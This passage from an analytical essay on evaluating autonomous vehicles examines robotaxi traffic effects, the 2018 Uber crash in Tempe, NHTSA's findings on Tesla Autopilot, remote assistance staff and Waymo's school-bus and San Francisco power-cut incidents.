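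These are forecasts, and checking them in a real city requires knowing what passengers would have done without robotaxis. Suppose robotaxis provide 1,000 trips a day, and for each trip a car drives four miles with a passenger and one mile empty to the next pickup.

| What passengers would otherwise have done | Trips | Car miles without robotaxis | Car miles with robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driven themselves | 500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
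| Taken a bus that runs anyway | 300 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Stayed at home | 200 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |

These passengers now account for two and a half times as much car traffic, so if robotaxis crash 80% less often per mile than human drivers, crashes involving these cars fall by only half. That is still a large benefit, which an evaluation of congestion alone would miss. Measuring only crashes per mile would overstate the benefit and leave out the congestion.

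The 200 new trips are a benefit too. Some of those passengers may be unable to drive because of a disability, and the service could let them get to a hospital or a job without asking a relative for a lift. But a wheelchair user gains nothing if the car has no ramp. The 300 former bus passengers presumably prefer the robotaxi, but if the bus company cuts its service after losing their fares, people who can't afford robotaxis will wait longer. This ripple effect might take years to appear.

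The table's proportions are invented, and different ones would change the result. If everyone had previously driven, traffic would rise by only a quarter, and it could fall if passengers shared rides. Researchers could measure all this, but not whether a hospital visit is worth more than somebody else's delay. That is why Topcu and colleagues say that choosing how to measure such impacts is as much a moral and political decision as a technical one.

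Gilbert is more hopeful than most critics about what fleets could do. Because a fleet can slow or smooth the traffic around it, he thinks it could help a city make road access cheaper or fairer, improve access to nutritious food and reduce road repairs. Whoever controlled the fleet would then be setting transport policy. Gilbert doesn't want companies to set that policy alone, and expects fleets will have to become public utilities or answer to public officials.

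### What professional drivers expect

People who drive for a living have a stake in autonomous vehicles. For *Moral and Social Ramifications of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Dubljević, Ajmeri and colleagues interviewed nine such drivers between December 2019 and March 2020, and described their study as an example of social-systems analysis. Four drove trucks, and five drove for Uber or Lyft, most of them students earning extra money.

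The drivers expected job losses, but they also named less obvious losses. If one passenger threatens another, a driver can step in or call the police. Some passengers want to talk, and one driver said that many people use Uber as their therapist. A truck driver called Christina (presumably a pseudonym) said that robots already loaded her trailer, so she could no longer go in and arrange the load, and she learned of their mistakes only on delivery.

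Others saw benefits. Bob, who drove for Uber or Lyft, was eager for fully autonomous cars and expected new industries to grow around them. Bill, a truck driver, thought the technology would hurt many people but create more opportunities than it eliminated. Allen, another ride-hailing driver, preferred public transport to self-driving cars and thought autonomous buses could benefit everyone.

Dubljević and colleagues compared the interviews with claims from an earlier study of experts. One claim was that losing driving jobs could be good, to the extent that the jobs are unsatisfying and unhealthy and other work is available. The researchers consider this claim disconfirmed because all nine drivers called driving a net positive. That conclusion is too strong, because the nine were volunteers who were still driving, and people who hated the job may already have left. Allen said that driving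 for Uber full-time in your thirties would be "an unimaginable hell".

The researchers defend their small number of interviews by saying that six usually bring out most of the themes. That is a fair defence of the list of concerns, but the interviews can't show how common each concern is or how many jobs will be lost. A city would need employment and earnings data for that. The interviews are better evidence of how unprepared drivers were. Almost all of them thought automation was at least ten years away, and the researchers say none had seriously considered another career, although Bob said he had plans. Within five years, driverless taxis were competing for passengers in San Francisco.

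The truck drivers also wanted a say. A recent requirement to use electronic logbooks had frustrated them, and one complained about rules made by people "who have never been in the truck". Better employment data would not address that complaint, because he was objecting to who makes the rules.

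## Whether a person in the driver's seat can make up for the machine's errors

Bainbridge's work on control rooms suggests that a person who only watches a machine drive will be less attentive than one who is driving. Developers who treat the person as a safeguard they can add to an already tested machine may therefore overestimate how safe the pair will be. Suppose a self-driving car's software misses one pedestrian in a thousand, and a careful human driver misses one in a hundred. A developer might put the human in the driver's seat as a backup and expect the pair to miss only one in 100,000, but the human's figure comes from people who were driving.

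### The crash in Tempe

Uber used safety drivers as this kind of backup. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of its test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

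The car was a Volvo SUV, and Uber's own automated driving system had been driving it for 19 minutes. The road was dry and lit, and the car was going about 44 miles an hour. Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, looked down about six seconds before the impact.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What the software predicted or did |
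|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's way |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's way |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary and travelling along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's way |
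| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; began a one-second delay before any braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

Vasquez looked up about one second before the impact and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

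The sensors had detected Herzberg early enough. But whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lanes. It could predict that a person would cross away from a crosswalk only after consistently classifying them as a pedestrian, which it never did with Herzberg.

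Uber had used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its safety drivers for people crossing in the middle of the road. Several drivers told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, yet Uber's engineers had left this hazard out of the software. Scenario tests of the software alone could have exposed the fault, so the crash also supports testing the machine as a driver.

### Why the car did not brake

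Uber's engineers limited how hard and how abruptly the software could brake because they worried that the car would brake violently for something that wasn't there. If avoiding a collision required more than that, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The safety driver was supposed to take over during that second, but the software didn't alert her when it began. In Tempe, the car traveled about 60 feet during the delay.

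After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limit allowed only if braking could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe, although hitting a pedestrian at 20 miles an hour is far less dangerous than hitting her at 39.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to give priority to either system's commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its standard system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British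 testing organisation, restaged the crash on a closed course, where a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it.

The NTSB found that Uber's system was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than the Volvo system it replaced. Uber accepted this because it was counting on the safety driver, so her presence affected the machine's design. This is a second reason to doubt the calculation that multiplies the two error rates. It assumes the machine would be the same with or without a backup, but a company that has a backup may settle for a weaker machine.

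### The safety driver's work

Uber required safety drivers to watch the road and the software, hold their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and record unusual events on a tablet. They could drive for up to ten hours, with breaks. Vasquez had completed the same loop 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

When Vasquez began her training, each car carried two people. One watched the road while the other logged events on a laptop. In the autumn of 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to put more cars on the road. The company argued that the new tablet had made logging simpler. The NTSB agreed, but pointed out that the remaining person now had more to do and had to look away from the road to do it. A second person might also have noticed a hazard or reminded the driver to watch for one.

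Video from inside the car shows that Vasquez was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. On the previous loop, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data show that she had not. Her streaming account was playing a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond.

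One crash can't show whether the software made Vasquez inattentive, since she might also have watched television in her own car. But nobody can look down for 26.5 seconds while steering by hand, so the automation at least made this degree of inattention possible. Other safety drivers were inattentive too. Uber seldom checked its videos of them, and usually only after somebody had reported a problem, but it still caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, and fired nine of them. There is no evidence that it checked Vasquez's videos before the crash, and in late 2017 it rewarded her for her performance.

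The NTSB calls this pattern automation complacency and cites studies of factory monitoring and air traffic control in which people watched automated systems too little. Research also shows that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, an assumption used in the supervisor calculation.

### Blame and the moral crumple zone

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risk inadequately, overseeing safety drivers ineffectively and doing too little to counter complacency, and it traced all three failings to a poor safety culture. It also listed as contributing factors Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

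DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reported that prosecutors had charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and that she had pleaded not guilty. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). The original charge carried at least a year in prison. ABC15's *Backup driver in self driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty* adds that her offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

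A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a person who works with an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, even if she had little control over what it did, and that this protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused pilots put the plane into a stall. American news reports focused on the pilots. Elish points out that under certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the machine has not failed by those standards, so the pilot is the only part of the system left to blame.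 Testing the machine separately can therefore affect who gets blamed as well as what evaluators learn.

Elish doesn't think people blame the operator after every accident. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and months of inquiry had found the manufacturer at fault before the public heard about the overdoses. Elish expects people to blame the operator when an accident becomes widely known right away and the operator appears to have been in a position to stop it.

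The Tempe crash met both conditions. Soon afterward, the city's police chief said that Uber "would likely not be at fault" and did not rule out charges against the safety driver.

It is harder to argue that Vasquez had little control. Her brakes and steering worked, her view was clear, and she had several seconds. Elish wrote before the NTSB's final report and thought Vasquez might have been looking at the tablet, which the data later ruled out. The NTSB also criticized the technology, and much of its report is about Uber's design choices and management, so Elish's concept fits the criminal case better than it fits the investigation.

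Whether Vasquez deserved punishment is a separate question from whether Uber could rely on her. A company that keeps catching its safety drivers on their phones has good evidence that some of them are not watching the road, even if the drivers are to blame.

### Partial automation and Tesla's Autopilot

In a partially automated car, the supervisor is a customer with no special training and no employer checking on her. In early trials of Google's self-driving car, employees stopped watching the road. Elish notes that the project decided it could not reasonably solve the "handoff problem", in which the car drives except in the most difficult situations. Its successor, Waymo, removed the driver instead.

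Tesla's Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the car in front, while the driver must supervise. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use and reported its findings in *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). The agency excluded 489 crashes, for instance because another vehicle was at fault or the data were insufficient. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.

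NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard was visible before 109 of these frontal crashes. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for more than ten seconds in 19. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before the crash or not at all, even though they had satisfied Tesla's attention checks.

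Another 111 crashes are better evidence that driver and machine can fail together. In these crashes, the driver turned the wheel enough to switch off the automatic steering, apparently without realising it, while the cruise control kept the car moving. The car drifted out of its lane. NHTSA found that rival systems let a driver adjust the steering and then resumed, whereas Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off. A test of the steering software alone would not have shown how often drivers would misunderstand this behaviour.

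NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined a weak check on drivers with a system that encouraged drivers to trust it, and called Tesla an outlier in the industry. Tesla disagreed, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, but recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings. Associated Press (2024) reported that Tesla tells owners the system cannot drive itself and they must always be ready to intervene.

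These findings don't show that Autopilot makes driving more dangerous. When a supervised car crashes because of the machine's error, the supervisor has by definition failed to correct it. The crash files would therefore be full of inattentive drivers even if drivers caught 999 of every 1,000 errors. NHTSA acknowledges that nobody knows Autopilot's true crash rate. Tesla mostly receives data about crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-recorded crashes.

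Digital Trends reports that in August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash in the Benavides case, with damages of about $243 million, and that a federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. The jury did not place all the blame on the driver, the outcome Elish might have feared, but it assigned most of the responsibility elsewhere than to Tesla. The verdict concerns one crash and does not measure how safe the system is.

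### Whether monitoring the driver repairs the problem

Developers can reply that engineering can solve the problem of an inattentive supervisor. A camera can track the driver's eyes, and the car can warn her when she looks away and switch off the driving system if she keeps doing it.

The Tempe crash gives this reply some support. Uber later installed cameras that alert a safety driver who looks away for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor. If the alert were set to sound after three seconds, it would have sounded during Vasquez's final glance about three seconds before the impact. On the NTSB's figures, she could have stopped in time by braking hard about two seconds before the impact, so she would have had about one second to look up, understand what she saw and brake, which is probably too little. But the camera would also have caught her 26.5-second glance more than 20 minutes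 earlier, and a supervisor could have ended the trip.

Uber's later testing could not show how much the cameras helped, because the company also put a second person back in the car, restored Volvo's emergency braking, removed the one-second delay and cut its top testing speed from 45 to 25 miles an hour.

Tesla's recall is a larger but less encouraging example. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that almost 99% of the cars had received the update by the end of 2025. But NHTSA had already opened an inquiry into whether the update worked, after 20 crashes in updated cars (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. With the cabin camera covered, NHTSA's tests found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall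 fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). The 20 crashes are hard to interpret without knowing how far the updated cars had driven.

Tesla has monitored drivers mainly by camera since 2024. Digital Trends notes that, according to the owner's manual, this monitoring does not activate in poor light, or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. In July 2026, somebody in British Columbia filmed a driver in large sunglasses who was apparently asleep while travelling at about 100 kilometres an hour. Some owners have reportedly fooled the camera with plastic doll heads.

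These are weaknesses of one company's monitoring, and some have obvious remedies. The car could prevent the system from being engaged whenever the camera cannot see the driver's eyes. A driver who looks at the road while thinking about something else is harder to deal with, because the camera measures where she is looking, not whether she has noticed a lorry. None of this evidence comes from a controlled trial, so it cannot show how many crashes good monitoring would prevent.

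### The Tesla investigations in late 2026

NHTSA has since also investigated Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a separate Tesla system that is also partial automation despite its name. In October 2025, it began examining 2.88 million cars after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes. In March 2026, it upgraded another investigation into the system's driving in poor visibility, which now covers about 3.2 million cars.

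In the crashes it reviewed for the second investigation, NHTSA (2026) found that the system either failed to detect that its cameras' view was impaired or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. In some further crashes, the warning also came too late for the driver to react. A driver watching the road may see the glare or dust, but she can't tell how badly it affects the cameras unless the car indicates it.

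Some investigations have gone against Tesla, but NHTSA closed one into sudden braking with no obstacle ahead, citing a low demonstrated hazard. The agency said the closure did not rule out a defect.

On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving engaged, but according to Digital Trends, investigators had not confirmed that the system was active. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described federal filings that listed one of the two systems as engaged in each crash. Redactions in the filings limit what the public can learn from them.

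Tesla has also begun to remove the driver. In September it started commercial service in Austin with a few cars that have no steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

### Evidence that would settle the question

To find out whether drivers catch a smaller share of errors as the software improves, a developer would have to follow the same drivers for months, through several versions, and count the errors they caught and missed. Engineers could identify the caught errors by simulating what the car would have done each time a driver took over, as Waymo has done with its test drives.

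To test whether partial automation makes driving safer overall, an insurer could compare claims for the same model of car with and without the feature, counting all the miles each car drives. Counting only the miles driven with the system on could make it look safe even if it prevented no crashes, because drivers may switch it on mainly on easy roads. The insurer would still have to allow for differences between the people who buy the feature and those who don't.

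Monitoring is easier to test, because a manufacturer can send different software to different cars. Suppose it randomly assigned half a million cars to its present monitoring and half a million to a stricter version, and each car drove 400 miles a month with the system engaged. Each group would cover 200 million miles in a month. If frontal crashes happened once every 5 million miles under the present monitoring and the stricter version halved them, the groups would have about 40 and 20 crashes, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

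These numbers are invented, but they show that a fleet as large as Tesla's could produce an answer quickly. The manufacturer would have to count every crash, including those that don't set off an airbag, and let outsiders check the records. It should also run the trial for much longer than a month, since drivers may respond to new warnings at first and later learn to ignore them.

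## Whether remote staff are part of the system being judged

Robotaxi companies that remove the safety driver still employ people in offices to help when the software's confidence is low. Leaving these people out of an evaluation may matter, depending on what help the car requests and how it uses their answers. In February 2026, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts asked seven American companies about this work, and their replies describe it in some detail.

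### How remote assistance works

*Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the remote staff at Aurora, a driverless truck company, to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. A truck might request help at an unusual road closure, and it follows a suggestion only if it can do so safely. If nobody answers, the truck's software is supposed to make it safe without help, for instance by pulling off the motorway.

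Waymo's agents work in a pool. According to Waymo's reply, when the software meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a free agent with the right certificate, sometimes even if it could confidently go ahead. The agent may check whether a car is clean, answer a question about the scene or suggest a path around an obstacle, and typically returns to the pool within seconds. The car stays in charge of the driving throughout. Waymo says the car usually resolves the question before an agent answers and can reject advice. In one of the company's videos, a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it.

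Companies give their remote staff different information. Zoox's staff can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up and can see the car's planned next move, while Motional's get only the data from the outside cameras and sensors. At May Mobility, the car proposes a manoeuvre outside its normal limits, and the agent approves it or suggests another. Waymo's agents don't follow a journey from the start, so they know little about a scene beyond what the car sends with its request.

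Remote driving, in which a person steers from a distance, is much more sensitive to connection delays than remote assistance and takes more staff. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) simulates remotely driven freight vehicles and shows losses growing rapidly below about 0.6 remote drivers per vehicle. Waymo has about one agent on duty for every 43 cars. According to *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023), German law at the time allowed only remote assistance on public roads.

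Of the seven companies, only Tesla lets remote staff drive its cars. As a last resort, they can take control of a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Tesla calls this rare, but a test of the software can't cover it because a person is driving. Waymo has a tool that lets a specialist prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, and says it has used the tool only in training.

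### Staffing, delay and question rates

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, which drove over 4 million miles a week. About half of its agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. An American team handles crashes, the police and towing. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only this team could move a stopped vehicle.

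Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, discussed the company's Philippine offices at a Senate hearing. He said the agents "provide guidance, they do not remotely drive the vehicles", according to SFist's *Some Waymo Robotaxis Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026). Senator Markey criticized the arrangement, calling it a safety issue for people overseas to influence American vehicles.

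The table combines the companies' letters with follow-up answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The delay is the time, in milliseconds, that a signal takes to travel one way between car and office.

| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay | Can staff drive the car? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140; 500 at worst | No |
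| Motional | Nevada | 300 from the car, 80 to it | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | At up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad | No, but can prompt a 2 mph creep |
| Zoox | United States | 333 at worst | No |

Markey's office treats these delays as a serious risk and cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. But it concedes that nobody has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous. A quarter of a second probably matters less than how long a person takes to look at the scene and answer. Waymo says only that this takes "a matter of seconds" on average, so a few waits could still be very long.

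None of the seven companies would disclose how often its cars request help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret, and May Mobility argued that companies' figures aren't comparable and could mislead. Motional did report that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now, but this doesn't show whether the total fell.

Waymo's staffing figures don't show how often agents help the cars either. The fleet drives four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If an answer takes 30 seconds of an agent's time, 70 agents could give up to 8,400 answers an hour, or one every three miles. They could also be idle for most of their shifts. The true rate could be anywhere in between, so outsiders can't check Markey's suspicion that the cars rely heavily on people or Waymo's description of the help as limited.

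### The school-bus violations

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that the city's schools recorded six cases of Waymo cars driving past such buses between May and 11 November 2025. In October, NHTSA began investigating a car that had driven around a bus and passed close to students getting off. The agency thought similar incidents had very likely occurred, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

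Austin's school district documented 19 violations. In one, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

Waymo explained the cause in a recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. Afterwards, a car stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the road.

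Engineers identified the fault in October, and Waymo installed a fix in every affected car between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December its Safety Board reviewed the evidence, including how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided on a recall. Waymo filed the notice on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

Tests of the car alone could in principle have caught this software fault before release. The fault may not be the whole explanation, though, because Atlanta's count starts in May and the August release can't have caused anything that happened before it. The recall notice also doesn't discuss whether remote agents played a part in any of the cases.

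Waymo believed the fix had made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the Austin district reported five more incidents in November after Waymo announced the update, and a 20th citation followed by 1 December. On 20 November the district had asked Waymo to stay off its streets while children were getting on and off buses, until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. A district spokesman said Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to keep operating when it has proof that its cars are breaking a traffic law. He points out that Waymo could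 also have put safety drivers back in the cars.

### The wrong answer on 12 January

A violation two months after the fix did involve a remote agent. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary facts, drawn partly from video.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus,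 and nobody crashed.

The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent was wrong. Markey's office asks whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection caused the error. The agent was in Michigan, and so was not one of Waymo's overseas staff. A delay of a fraction of a second probably does not explain the error either, because the signals stayed on until after the Waymo had left. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the passing vehicles prompted the question to the agent, but the NTSB's account gives only the order of events.

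Five people also drove past the bus that morning, and the Waymo was doing better than they were until it received the answer. If evaluators had scored the software only on recognising the bus and stopping, it would have passed the evaluation. The violation came from the combination of the car's query, the agent's wrong answer and a rule that let the car act on that answer.

The companies' assurance that their cars reject bad advice doesn't cover every kind of advice. A car can check a path suggested by a remote agent against its sensors and wait if a cyclist is in the way. But when it requests help because it can't determine whether a bus's signals are on, it has no independent way to check the agent's answer.

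How often a car makes mistakes depends partly on how it uses a remote agent's answers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that when a bus has its signals on, the car alone would misjudge them as off once in 100 cases, and an agent once in 50. A car that always follows the agent's answer would pass the bus illegally once in 50 cases, twice as often as it would without the agent. If it drives on only when both judge the signals to be off, it would pass illegally once in 5,000 cases, provided their mistakes are unrelated. They may well be related, since the agent sees the bus through the car's cameras and glare could mislead both. The stricter rule would also leave cars waiting for some buses that have turned their signals off. To choose between the rules, a developer needs to measure the agent's mistakes as well as the car's.

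### Whether the fix worked

The NTSB is also investigating a 14 January incident involving a bus on a special-needs route. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another on 25 March. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the agency wants to identify the causes of these later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026.

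Violations continued after the fix, but it may still have made them less frequent. Cars with the August fault were widely on the road for about nine weeks. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove some 18 million miles in that time. By February 2026 it was driving that far in less than five weeks, and NHTSA opened its query almost a year after the fix. The number of incidents after the fix could therefore have exceeded the number before it even if the rate per mile had fallen sharply.

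Six months or more without a citation is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out violations, because a citation requires somebody to record the car and issue the ticket. The first event that Waymo traced to the August fault, in which a car slowed to 5 miles an hour and then kept going, led to no citation. Schools also close for the summer, which leaves fewer opportunities for violations.

The public doesn't know how many of the later violations followed an answer from a remote agent. If several did, changing how the car weighs obstructing a bus could not have prevented them, and the remedy would have to include the agents' training, the wording of the questions or the rule for acting on the replies. Waymo says it logs every interaction between an agent and a car, so NHTSA could ask for the logs and identify which violations followed an agent's answer.

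### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark across the city. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes Waymo cars freezing mid-ride and videos of several stopped in the street with hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the software sometimes also asked an agent to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution left over from the company's early days. With so many lights out, the requests came in faster than agents could answer them. Waymo later told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) that cars which ask for confirmation wait until an agent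 responds. It also said that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

A simple queueing calculation shows how quickly this can go wrong. The numbers are illustrative, since Waymo has not published the real ones. Suppose N cars are in the dark area, c agents are free to help them, each answer takes s minutes, and each car drives for d minutes between questions. When the agents can't keep up, they give c/s answers a minute between them, so each car gets one every N × s/c minutes. Taking away the time it spends driving and being answered leaves the time it spends in the queue:

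wait = N × s/c − d − s

If the result is zero or less, there is no steady queue. With 400 cars and one minute per answer, the formula gives:

| Minutes of driving between questions | Agents free | Wait for each answer to begin | Cars stopped at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 40 | None | 20 |
| 9 | 40 | None | 40 |
| 4 | 40 | 5 minutes | 240 |
| 4 | 80 | None | 80 |

The agents cope easily when each car needs help every 20 minutes or so, and can just keep up when each needs it every ten. If the cars need help about twice as often as that, 240 of the 400 are standing still. The formula uses averages, so in practice short queues would form at lower rates too, when several cars happened to need help at once.

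The software in the third row is no worse at crossing a junction than the software in the first. A test of one car with one remote agent would go well, and the problem would appear only when hundreds of cars needed help at once. Researchers had anticipated this problem. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) applies queueing theory to driverless taxis whose requests arrive in groups, and bases the number of staff on the size of the group. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) considers a case in which 147,000 vehicles need a remote driver at the same time and the United States has only about 19,000 remote drivers.

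A commentator at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noticed that the stopped robotaxis were also blocking each other, and pointed out that staff might need to move particular cars first to clear the jam. An agent who takes the next request from a pool has no reason to know which cars those are. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) describes one way to organise this work, in which a fleet manager oversees all the vehicles and operators help individual ones.

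Some of the stopped cars obstructed emergency vehicles. Mayor Daniel Lurie phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask the company to take its cars off the road, and it did, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo later told the CPUC that cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company didn't say how many cars had stalled. At a hearing before city supervisors, Waymo apologised and said that the surge had also slowed its hotline for emergency crews, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). Both sides agreed that the city's emergency crews were doing too much of the work of removing disabled cars.

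Waymo's main remedy was to change the software. It is giving the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively, which moves them from the third row of the table towards the second. This is cheaper than doubling the staff, but it gives up some of the checks that the company once thought prudent and deals with only one cause of mass requests. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Koopman as saying that regulators should now require proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

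### The companies' case

All seven companies say that the car remains the driver and that their staff give it advice, though Tesla makes an exception for its last resort. They have good arguments. Agents can't prevent a crash that develops in a second or two, so the software has to do all the emergency braking and swerving. Waymo has about 43 cars for each agent on duty, so its staff could not be secretly driving the fleet. Human drivers also phone a dispatcher or ask a police officer for directions, and nobody concludes that they can't drive. A car that loses its connection is supposed to find a safe place to stop, so in the worst case the passenger is late.

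In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD also audited Waymo's remote assistance, visiting one site and reviewing its training and practices. According to Waymo, the audit confirmed that these followed the industry's best practice. That is some evidence that the work really is assistance, but it doesn't show how often the agents' answers are right.

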